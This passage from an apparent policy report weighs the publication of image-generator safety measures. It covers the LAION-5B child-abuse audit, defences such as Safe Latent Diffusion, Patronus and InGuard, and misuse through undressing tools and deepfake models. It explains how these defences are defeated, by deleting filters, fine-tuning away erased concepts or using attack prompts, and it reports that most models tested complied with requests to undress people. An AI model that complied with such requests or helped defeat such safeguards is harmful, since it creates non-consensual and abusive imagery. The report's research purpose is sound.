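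Users learn that a filter exists as soon as it refuses a request, but silent monitoring of their accounts can go unnoticed. The operator of a closed generator can also change its filter between attacks. The developer of a downloaded model can't change the filter in copies users already have, and those users can try to get around it as often as they like without anyone seeing.

In 2004, Swire discussed this difference with readers of Full Disclosure, a mailing list about security flaws. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this may not be possible when the program runs on somebody else's system (quoted in Aitel's *Re: Security & Obscurity*, 2004). Attackers can run downloaded image models as often as they need, as Aitel said, but they can't do this with closed services that limit attempts.

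The finished theory appeared in 2004. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it in a table of four cases, which differ in how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders. This report adds the image-generation examples below.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: the subjects that a filter covers | Information sharing: an unrepaired flaw in a hosted filter |
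| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: the fact that a well-known service has a filter | Military: the secret key of a watermark |

Swire thinks the usual case for open source depends on three assumptions: disclosure tells attackers little they don't know, it leads to better defences, and it spreads those defences to others who need them. These assumptions hold poorly for an army, which knows who its soldiers are, can tell them a secret without telling the enemy, and can order them to use a new defence. Disclosure helps more when many outsiders depend on a system and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to act.

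The developer of an open image model can't privately warn every company that uses it, because it doesn't know them all, and it can't order them to add a filter. But the operator of a closed model can have its own staff install a defence. Openness therefore makes fixes harder to spread but makes public documentation more valuable to downstream developers.

Swire's theory is harder to use for a borderline case. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, notes that it ranks its factors only as high or low, and that defenders can easily underestimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, for example by assuming that a discovery will take weeks when it takes days. Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate. Researchers inferred the hidden stages of DALL·E's filters with an ordinary outsider's access, which is a good reason for operators to assume that attackers learn a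 lot from each attempt.

### Whether a fix exists and what it costs to spread

Disclosure can help defenders only if they can act on it. Besides the questions about attackers discussed in the case for secrecy, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have found the information anyway, how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

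Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, while people in computer security were used to publishing such things.

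A flaw without a good remedy doesn't always lead to widespread attacks. According to a retrospective on the blog Computer Architecture Today, the fixes prompted by the disclosure of Spectre, a flaw in the design of computer processors, might have come too late, but hardly anyone had used the attacks because they were so complicated and depended so much on the particular machine. This helps correct the calculation above, in which every unrepaired copy becomes easier to attack as soon as the design is public.

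For image generators, whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on both the safety measure and who runs the model. A company can fix a gap in what a filter covers by adding another filter, but it has no remedy when users delete the filter.

Detecting forbidden pictures partly substitutes for preventing them, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a detector can work well in a test and still be impractical to deploy. For example, a company might have to monitor everyone's calls and tolerate false alarms to catch criminals who imitate voices on the telephone. Scanning private messages for intimate pictures would raise similar problems.

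| | Downloaded open model | Hosted open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can install a fix? | Whoever has the copy | The host, for its own users | The operator, for all users |
| How often can an attacker try? | Without limit | As often as the host allows, but without limit on a downloaded copy | As often as the operator allows |
| What can secrecy protect? | Very little | A filter that belongs to the host | The filter and its settings |
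| Who most needs a description of the filter? | Companies building products | Companies choosing a host | Business customers and outside reviewers |

Users of a hosted open model are in much the same position as those of a closed service if the host runs its own filter and updates it quickly. If the host relies on the filter that came with the model, the developer's fix does not protect them until the host installs it.

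A closed operator can make the best use of a reported flaw, because one repair protects every user. But it may not need to publish its filter's design to get such reports. Shevlane and Dafoe note that large technology companies employ many researchers and are often the most likely to discover a defence themselves. An operator can also invite outsiders to test its service. A small company that has downloaded an open model has neither advantage and depends more on what the developer publishes.

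## What outsiders have found and built with open image models

Supporters of publication expect outsiders to find flaws that developers missed and to build better protections, and open image models provide a test of both expectations. The most serious flaw outsiders have found is that Stable Diffusion's training data included child abuse images, which they could discover because the data was public. Most of the protections they have built required access to a model's weights.

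### A public list that nobody had checked

The German non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion models on parts of it. Each link comes with a caption, the picture's size and an estimate of how likely the picture is to be unsafe for work. LAION did not distribute the pictures, so anyone training a model had to download them from the links.

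Before releasing the list, LAION tried to remove illegal pictures with CLIP and a set of keywords. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, called this a missed opportunity in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). One keyword was "underaged", a legal term that an image model hardly learns to recognise and that people who post abuse images avoid. Thiel said LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while compiling the list, with help from a child safety organisation.

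People had suspected a problem for some time. In August 2022 someone reported a disturbing entry to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the list. A LAION engineer replied and removed the entry seven months later, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later found another suspicious caption and alerted Thiel.

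This case fits poorly with the "many eyes" argument, because the list was public for at least sixteen months before anyone measured the problem. The law was one obstacle. Most American institutions, including Thiel's, may not look at such pictures even to confirm what they are, so Thiel needed a way to identify them without seeing them.

### How the audit worked

The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of a picture, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The match survives small changes to the picture. But the service accepted only five requests a second by default, and at that rate 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore combined it with other methods that picked out likely candidates:

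1. The team selected links that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA. The service fetched the pictures, so Stanford never downloaded them.
2. The team sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such material. They confirmed the matches and weeded out mistakes.
3. For each confirmed picture, the team searched LAION's published CLIP embeddings for the most similar pictures and submitted those to PhotoDNA as well.
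4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, looked for abuse images that PhotoDNA did not know. The Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
5. The team also compared exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a database of known abuse images. Changing a single detail of a picture breaks this kind of match.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one segment of the dataset, a search for pictures similar to the first 27 matches found 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of these, or about one in 22. The 88 included 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times.

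The links, the classifier's scores, the embeddings and the exact fingerprints came with the dataset, so Thiel did not need the weights of any image generator for this.

### How many images there were

The report counted 3,226 suspected abuse images, according to 404 Media, which saw it before publication. Outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them. Press figures differ partly because some outlets used the larger number and others the smaller. *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported more than 3,200, while MediaPost reported at least 1,008. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives 1,673, which matches neither. Stanford revised the report six times in the week after publication and once more in April 2024, which may have added to the confusion.

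Even the larger number amounts to only about one in every 1.8 million pictures. Thiel considered it a significant undercount, because about 30 per cent of the links his team checked no longer worked and the lists of known abuse images are incomplete. He guessed that the true number could be two to five times as high.

The audit did not establish how much these pictures affected the models. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images. Thiel writes that the abuse images probably had some influence beyond this, and is especially concerned about repeated pictures, which can lead a model to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

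### Withdrawal and return

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months, and that it could have acted much sooner. The complaint is fair, but the person who first approached the Stanford team had already tried and failed to get the problem dealt with, and the team reported the links to child protection organisations so that the pictures themselves could be taken down.

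Cleaning the list was difficult because the repositories that held it recorded every change. Anyone who compared a new version without the abuse images to the old one could have learned exactly where to find those images. Thiel came to doubt that LAION could repair the dataset at all without revealing their locations.

LAION obtained about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, and another 3,114 from Thiel. These matched 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION deleted them along with tens of millions of other links that its classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious. Someone with an old copy of the dataset can now delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links led to abuse images.

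The cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. The original may have contained more links to known abuse images than the 2,236 that LAION calls a strict upper bound, because LAION compared exact fingerprints, which miss a known picture that someone has resized. The fingerprint lists also could not include abuse images that nobody had reported. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for data on this scale, and it advises others who compile datasets to get fingerprints from the same organisations.

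The new version is also slightly less open than the old one, because researchers have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download it.

### What the audit says for and against openness

Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Human Rights Watch (2024) used the same access to find personal photographs of 720 Australian and Brazilian children in the data. LAION confirmed private information at only some of the 399 links Human Rights Watch reported, but it removed every link it could match.

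Outsiders cannot scan a closed dataset for abuse images. OpenAI says it doesn't use LAION's data, but that doesn't establish what its own data contains. Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted their developers to make their training data available for audit. Fortune (2023) notes that Stanford had scanned only LAION's dataset, so other public datasets might contain abuse images too.

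A developer can also audit data privately. After training the first Imagen model on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller list, Google's staff examined the list and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google did not release the model. This protected the public from that one model, but LAION-400M stayed online until Thiel's report led LAION to withdraw it as well.

The audit is also evidence against careless publication. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that a crawl of the whole internet should perhaps have stayed in a research project, and that nobody should have made it public "without a lot more rigorous attention". By the time LAION withdrew the list, developers had trained models on it and people had downloaded those models.

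These two conclusions are compatible. If LAION had checked its links against lists of known abuse images before publishing, it would have removed most of what Thiel found, and outsiders could still have looked for the rest. Thiel objected to the missing check, and he told Hendrix that he did not oppose open models.

However, disclosure can bring bad publicity, which gives developers an unwelcome incentive to disclose nothing. Thiel expected people to present his findings as a problem with open models, even though only an open dataset could have produced them. He also observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training, though he did not say that bad publicity was the reason.

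The published data also could not show which abuse images a particular model had learned from. In response to the report, Stability AI said it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. An auditor would therefore need a record of that subset and of which images were still online when the developer downloaded it. Neither the full list nor the model's weights can replace that record.

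### Removing a concept and steering away from it

Outsiders have also used open models to build protections. The two methods usually used for comparison, both from 2023, required access to the generator's internals.

Erased Stable Diffusion, by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the part of the network that connects words to the picture until a word such as "nudity" has about as much effect as a blank. Because this changes the weights in the model file, a user cannot undo it by deleting a line of code.

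Safe Latent Diffusion, by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model removes noise. An ordinary diffusion model makes two estimates at each step, one with the user's prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third estimate from a description of unwanted content and pushes the picture away from it. In simplified form, the program uses the estimate

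e = u + g × [(p − u) − s × (q − u)]

where u is the estimate without a prompt, p the one with the user's prompt and q the one for unwanted content. The numbers g and s set how strongly the program follows the prompt and avoids the unwanted content. If u is 2, p is 5, q is 6 and g is 2, the program without the safety term (s = 0) uses 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. With s at 0.5, it uses 2 + 2 × (3 − 2) = 4, and the picture moves less far in the direction that the prompt and the unwanted content share. The actual method also varies the correction across the picture.

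In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with their own defence. They attacked each one with 931 human-written sexual prompts and with prompts from two automated attack programs. They generated five pictures per prompt and counted an attack as successful if human judges found at least one picture unsafe.

| Model or defence | Prompts written by people | First attack program | Second attack program |
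|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, undefended | 40% | 47% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | 32% | 15% | 21% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 11% | 15% | 41% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 9% | 5% | 28% |
| Patronus | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Rando and colleagues expected careful data selection to work much better than a filter on the output. The figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, give this view only limited support. The model did far better against attack programs, but only a little better against prompts written by people. Some of its advantage may also come from researchers having developed these attacks on older models.

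How well Safe Latent Diffusion worked depended heavily on its strength setting. At medium strength, 33 per cent of the prompts written by people still succeeded against it, compared with 11 per cent at the strongest setting.

All of these figures concern users who only write prompts. Someone who runs Safe Latent Diffusion at home can set s to zero, and someone with the weights of Erased Stable Diffusion can fine-tune it to restore the erased concept. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Erased Stable Diffusion on 200 captioned sexual pictures, and after one step its pictures closely matched sexual prompts. SafeGen, a later method that also changes the weights, lasted about ten steps.

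### Making a defence harder to undo

Patronus is an attempt to build a protection that survives fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels. Li and colleagues first retrained the decoder to produce a blank when the compressed picture is sexual, and a normal picture otherwise. This builds the output filter into a part the generator needs.

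They then trained the model against simulated attackers. In each round, the program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on sexual pictures for 20 steps. It measures how much the copy has relearned and adjusts the original so that the next copy relearns less. It also trains the original on harmless pictures to keep it useful. The procedure runs for 1,500 rounds and varies the attacker's settings.

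Li and colleagues used CLIP to score how closely the pictures matched the sexual prompts. A black picture scores about 15. The two older methods scored well over 30 after fine-tuning. Patronus stayed at about 17.5 through 500 steps of fine-tuning, and its pictures for harmless prompts were about as good as the original model's.

The researchers looked for the protection's limit and published it. The protection held against attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 steps, but beyond that the model began to produce occasional unsafe pictures. The older methods had failed against 200 pictures and fewer than 20 steps, so an attacker now needs ten times the data and 25 times the computation.

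That could discourage a casual user but not a determined one. The pornography collection the researchers used in training contains about 50,000 pictures, so 2,000 are not hard to find. The tests covered only sexual content, and the people who built the defence also ran them. Patronus can't protect Stable Diffusion 1.4 in practice, because anyone can download the original without it. A developer would have to apply the method to a new model before release and never publish the unprotected weights.

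Publishing a limit as specific as "2,000 pictures and 500 steps" is useful because other researchers can try to break it, and Li and colleagues have released their code for that purpose. Black Forest Labs gave no such measurement for its claim about tampering.

### Guardrails inside the generator

*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, addresses how to protect a service without refusing too many harmless requests or wasting computing power. Alibaba also develops Qwen-Image, one of the five open models tested, so the team are outsiders only to models from other companies.

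InGuard has three parts. The first grades the prompt as benign, risky or unsafe, using the numbers that the generator's text encoder has already produced. Ordinary prompt filters, such as the DiffGuard checker of 2024, are separate programs that process the text in their own way. InGuard refuses unsafe prompts. For risky ones, the second part changes the encoder's numbers to weaken the forbidden meaning, so that the user may still get a harmless picture. The third part checks the picture while it is still forming.

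That check is possible because the models in these tests move from noise to picture along a roughly predictable path. At time t, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, the network estimates the direction v in which the picture is changing. The program can then project the end of the path:

finished picture ≈ current picture + (1 − t) × v

Suppose a value in the picture is 4 when a quarter of the path is complete, and the network estimates its rate of change, v, as 8. The projected final value is 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. The estimate of v is imperfect, so the projected picture is blurry at first, but a classifier can often recognise the scene well before the end. If the scene is forbidden, InGuard stops generation at that point, which saves at least half of the steps.

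Across the five models, 97.9 to 98.8 per cent of the results on the team's own prompts were safe. InGuard matched or beat a conventional pair of filters, one before the generator and one after it, on safety, and it interfered with harmless requests 57.5 to 73.5 per cent less. An independent test on other prompts would be more convincing, because the team trained InGuard's prompt classifier on prompts from the same collection.

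InGuard leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so a company can easily add it, but a home user can just as easily leave it out. It therefore suits services that host an open model. The operator of a closed model could use the same technique with no risk that users would remove it, so closed services can gain some of the benefit of research on open models.

The same paper contains an outside check on the "high resilience" that Black Forest Labs claims for FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base. The Alibaba team ran all five models without a guardrail on prompts derived from pornographic pictures, and an automatic judge examined the results. FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base, a larger version of the 4B model, produced forbidden pictures for 30.5 per cent of the prompts. The other four models did so for 47.1 to 76.9 per cent.

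On an older set of attack prompts, however, the rate for the FLUX.2 model was 52.8 per cent, and three of its four rivals did better. Outsiders could run these tests without Black Forest Labs' permission, and the results suggest that the company's model is more resistant than most, but not in every test and not by enough to do without filters.

### What classifiers catch

Outsiders who want to replace a filter can choose from several public image classifiers that differ in what they detect. NudeNet detects nudity and exposed body parts, Q16 detects pictures that people would find morally offensive, and LAION's classifier scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe for work. *InGuard* warns that a developer who needs to block gore must test or adapt these classifiers for that purpose. The label "safety classifier" hides these differences, as it did with Stable Diffusion's filter.

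The search of LAION-5B also tested LAION's classifier. Most of the abuse images that the fingerprints identified scored above 0.99 on its scale from 0 to 1. LAION gives 0.95 as the lowest score, although its log of the work mentions 92 samples below that. Either way, the classifier had recognised nearly all of them as explicit. LAION had published the scores but left the pictures in the list, and Thiel says that the developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained on high-scoring pictures as well.

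The detector worked reasonably well, and the failure was in how people used its results. This supports publishing such scores, since they helped Thiel choose where to look, but information about a risk protects people only if someone acts on it.

### Which findings developers adopted

The clearest cases of outsiders' work being adopted involve LAION's data. In early 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison a dataset of links by changing the pictures behind them. LAION responded by computing a fingerprint of every picture, so users could check whether a download was still the original. A year later, LAION also used those fingerprints to find the abuse images.

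Re-LAION-5B resulted from an outside finding. LAION has urged everyone who still has the old list to switch to the new one, but it cannot make them, because data that people have copied is as hard to recall as a model.

Some outside tools have reached widely used software. Hugging Face added Safe Latent Diffusion to its Diffusers library, but developers had to choose it over the ordinary option. NudeNet is common in open-source moderation systems, according to *InGuard*. Developers can adopt such tools easily because they don't need to retrain a model.

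It is harder to tell whether outsiders' work has influenced the weights of released models. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommended that developers check training pictures against lists of known abuse images or work with child safety organisations. Black Forest Labs did this with the Internet Watch Foundation for FLUX.2, but may well have done so without the recommendation. Methods for removing concepts from a model have been available for years, yet all five generators the Alibaba team tested still produced pornography for at least three in ten prompts.

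Thiel also wanted websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the report. The removal came days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old research models. Three months later, a case study on Thorn from Partnership on AI (2024) still described models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as offenders' most popular way to generate CSAM.

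## Misuse of open image models and what it says about publication

People have used open image models to make sexual pictures of women and children, which is the most serious objection to releasing such models. It isn't necessarily an objection to publishing how their safety measures work. Someone who makes such a picture may have relied on published documentation, released weights or the absence of a filter, and each calls for a different remedy. In every case below, it helps to ask whether the abuse would have happened even if the developer had kept its safety measures secret.

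### The undressing tools on Hugging Face

The most detailed recent evidence concerns Spaces, small web programs that let anyone try an AI model in a browser. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million of them. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined the safeguards in these programs, the models behind them and the requests people send.

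On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories. They then used a language model to review the source code of those that produce images or video, which numbered nearly 500, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3 per cent, or about 15, checked the finished image or video, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph.

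That figure covers only filters in a Space's own code. A model may also refuse a request because of its training, so the researchers tested the models behind Hugging Face's nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each one, in plain words, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied. One request per model can't establish how often they comply, but the researchers didn't disguise what they wanted, and making such a request requires no knowledge of a filter's concepts or thresholds.

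To find out what people ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces and logged the requests for a week. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages and returned only an error message. A language model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of submission | Share | Approximate number |
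|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual submissions | 655 |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual submissions | 53 |

AI Forensics counted 53 requests involving children, which would be 4.9 per cent of all submissions, but its later note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts the share at up to 4.5 per cent. Only 3.6 per cent of the requests involved recognisable public figures. Most of the others showed ordinary people, although the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures were AI-generated rather than photographs.

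Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 per cent as a lower bound for such tools, because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. That is reasonable if they mean compared with Spaces that do advertise sexual use. But a user who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would count as another submission. Since the researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or addresses, nobody knows how many people made the 1,081 submissions.

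The tools may also attract an unusual group of users. Someone who wants to remove the background from a holiday photo can use ChatGPT or Gemini, but both refuse to undress people, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. People whose requests are refused have a reason to look for an unfiltered tool. The 73 per cent is therefore a fair warning to anyone who runs an unfiltered editing tool, but a poor estimate of what people in general want from image generators.

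### A missing filter, not a published one

None of the study's three parts suggests that abusers learned anything from published safety documentation. Downloadable weights mattered indirectly, because people needed them to build these Spaces. But the users of a Space never handle the weights. They send a picture and a request to a program on someone else's computer, where a filter would restrict them about as much as a closed service's filter does. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that people who make such images typically use cloud services like these instead of running a model themselves. Much of the misuse of open models therefore happens on services where a filter could work.

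The study is also discouraging for supporters of publication. Most of the few Spaces that checked their pictures used the old Stable Diffusion filter, which anyone can download with its code. The creators of the other Spaces could have added it but didn't. Some presumably wanted a tool without a filter, while others may not have thought about it. Better documentation could help only the second group, and even they need more than a description, since they already had free access to a working filter.

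One kind of publication did help abusers. Hugging Face users post reviews comparing undressing services on price and on how well the results preserve the victim's face. These reviews have nothing to do with how safety measures work, so Hugging Face could delete them all without making any filter harder for outsiders to examine.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. AI Forensics informed the company before publication and took some of its comments into account. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, which cites the magazine WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of editing tools adopt safeguards and said it was working on this. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

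Hassan asked the company to explain that claim by 20 August and to say how many Spaces it had identified and removed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

The company's technical objection has some force. A Space contains whatever code its creator has written, so there is no standard point at which Hugging Face could insert a filter. Bouchaud and Faddoul responded with a prototype that avoids this difficulty by testing the Spaces instead of watching their users. It compares a test picture with the picture that a Space returns, and in outline it applies this rule:

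flag the Space if face similarity > t and sexual content > s

Here t and s are thresholds that the tester chooses. Both conditions are necessary, because an edit that keeps the face may have changed only the background, and a nude picture of somebody who doesn't exist is not non-consensual intimate imagery. Testers can compare faces with ArcFace and detect nudity with NudeNet, both of which are free.

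The prototype also has to operate each Space automatically. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83 per cent used Gradio, a toolkit that normally lets other programs send requests to a Space. When Bouchaud and Faddoul ran the system in August, it still found several Spaces that would undress people, so Hugging Face had not removed them all by then.

Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the method isn't foolproof. The threshold for similar faces is arbitrary, and a nudity detector can miss a degrading picture of a person who is still dressed. The system also can't catch a tool that draws a celebrity without an uploaded picture. They give no error rates. A creator could also pass the test and then change the Space. They have not refuted Hugging Face, which was talking about checking every request, but a host that can't do that could still use such a test to find and remove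 the worst tools.

The prototype is itself a safety measure with a published design. A creator who reads about it could try to make a Space recognise the test and pass it. Hugging Face could respond by changing the test pictures. These are easy to replace and keep secret, so they are closer to a real key than anything in Stable Diffusion's filter.

AI Forensics also had to decide whether to publish its findings, because people can use a report on unfiltered tools to find them. Bouchaud and Semenzin judged that not publishing would do more harm, since people were already using the tools on a large scale. Their experiment partly supports this, as their unadvertised Spaces received hundreds of sexual requests within a week. But the experiment ended before publication, so it can't show whether the publicity brought more users.

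### Models made to depict real people

In other cases the weights are much more directly involved. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used metadata from Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to count fine-tuned versions of open image models made to depict a particular real person. It found nearly 35,000 such versions, most of them on Civitai, and 96 per cent of them depicted women. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

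The numbers are large, but they don't measure how many abusive pictures exist. A person may download fifty models and never use them, or make thousands of pictures with just one. A model of a real person can also be used to make innocent portraits, although Hawkins and colleagues found that many of the descriptions pointed to sexual use.

The makers of these versions needed released weights, because they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and Flux models. A filter on the finished picture would not have stopped them or the people who downloaded their models, whether its workings were secret or public, because both groups could run the models without it.

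Offenders who make CSAM also had no use for published details of the Stable Diffusion filter, because deleting a filter is easier than studying it. The words the filter screens for had been public for two years when the case study on Thorn reported that offenders preferred models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Such models are hard to withdraw, as events on Civitai show. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed Civitai's promise to remove every model of an identifiable person and expected this to take down all 35,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

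Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that one prolific uploader mentioned ties to a project to archive Civitai's models. Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, but it had not banned the uploader's account when the article appeared. Even so, 5,000 is only about a seventh of the Oxford count, so Civitai's ban probably made such models harder to find, though it could not delete the copies people had saved.

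A few models and websites seem to account for a large share of the misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) examined AI videos shared online, forum discussions and the earlier history of image generators, and found that a small number of models produced a disproportionate share of sexual AI video. One was Wan 2.x, a family of video models from Alibaba. A few sites, including Civitai, distributed most of its variants. The pattern is much the same for images. Decisions by a handful of developers and hosts could therefore matter a great deal, whatever they publish about their filters.

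### Grok, a closed case

Closed models have also had scandals. The largest recent one involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that could create and edit pictures on the social network X. In early January 2026, AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from X. According to Journal du Net's *Images dénudées par l'IA sur Hugging Face*, more than half showed lightly dressed people, of whom 81 per cent were women and 2 per cent appeared to be minors. Many of the people in the pictures had not consented.

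These figures can't be compared directly with those from Hugging Face. The Grok study counted finished pictures, while the decoy Spaces produced none and recorded only requests, most of them explicitly sexual. A picture of a lightly dressed person isn't always sexual or abusive. The sample of 20,000 images also doesn't show how many Grok made in total. But the sample alone contained more than 10,000 pictures of lightly dressed people, enough to show that a developer who keeps the weights private can still have a serious problem.

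The analysis covered the pictures, not what users knew, so it can't rule out that some users had studied Grok's safeguards. With so many pictures, it seems very unlikely that this was typical. People could use Grok in the same place they shared the results, and it produced what they asked for. The failure was again a missing or weak safety measure, this time on a service that its operator fully controlled.

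xAI could at least change the service for every user at once, and it says that it has since added filters. This is a reason to prefer closed models if the filters work, but the company's statement is not a measurement. OpenAI's system card, for comparison, gives the percentage of difficult prompts that still produced a forbidden picture. Stan mentions a way of wording requests that people were known to use as a workaround with Grok, so any refusals did not stop everyone.

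The new filters also came too late for the people in the first pictures, because users had spread the images on a social network before xAI acted. Authorities in the United Kingdom and the European Union went on to open investigations. A closed operator can correct its filter quickly, but it can't recall pictures that users have shared, just as Stability AI can't recall a model it has released.

### Marginal risk in six steps

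All these studies count misuse, or requests for it. A count can't show how much harm would remain if nobody had released the weights, because some of the same people would have used something else. The harm that a release adds is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm with the open model − harm without it

Suppose that people make 1,000 abusive pictures a month with an open model. Without it, they would still make 600 of them with paid undressing websites and 100 with ordinary photo-editing software, but would not make the other 300. The marginal risk is then 300 pictures a month rather than all 1,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

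Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to intimate imagery, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. They propose six steps for a complete assessment:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how great the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that open models add.
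5. Consider how easily society can defend itself against this added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They think the debate about open models has been so heated partly because researchers covered different steps without saying so. One person points to thousands of abusive pictures, and another replies that people made such pictures before. Both can be right because they are answering different parts of the question.

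Intimate imagery involves several threats. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photo to a website needs a convenient service, while a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on an actress and an offender who makes CSAM on a computer at home both need the model's weights. An assessment that treats these as one threat will probably recommend a measure that works against only one of them, so it is better to assess the teenager's case separately.

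The risk was already considerable before Stable Diffusion. Some websites claim to have sold AI-generated nudes since 2018, four years before its release, according to an article from USENIX, a computing research association. Such sites require no technical skill, and some charge as little as six cents a picture. But Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the important change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models made it easy for anyone to target any woman with a single photo. Both accounts can be true if the early tools were worse or less widely known.

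Existing defences mostly act after somebody has made the picture. Social networks can remove it, and Bouchaud and Semenzin describe a 2024 European directive that requires countries to criminalise making such pictures and then sharing them publicly. These measures do less about pictures that stay on a phone or pass between friends. Closed services can also refuse requests, though White Circle's tests of OpenAI and Google models showed that these refusals sometimes fail.

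The research is weakest on added risk, and none of the later studies supplies the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues found missing in 2024. The Oxford count shows that people made and downloaded a great many models that could not exist without released weights. This is strong evidence that the weights matter to hobbyists, but it doesn't show what those hobbyists would otherwise have done. AI Forensics showed that there is demand for free undressing tools, but did not ask the users where they would have gone next. *Video Deepfake Abuse* comes closest to a comparison because it traces sexual videos to the models that made them. It gives each model's share of existing videos, but not the number that depended on that model being available.

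Undressing websites are also an imperfect baseline because even one that opened in 2018, before Stable Diffusion existed, may well run on an open model today. If it does, some of the harm that seems to come from an alternative to open models actually depends on them. The figure of 600 pictures for the paid websites in the example above would then be too high, and the marginal risk would be greater than 300.

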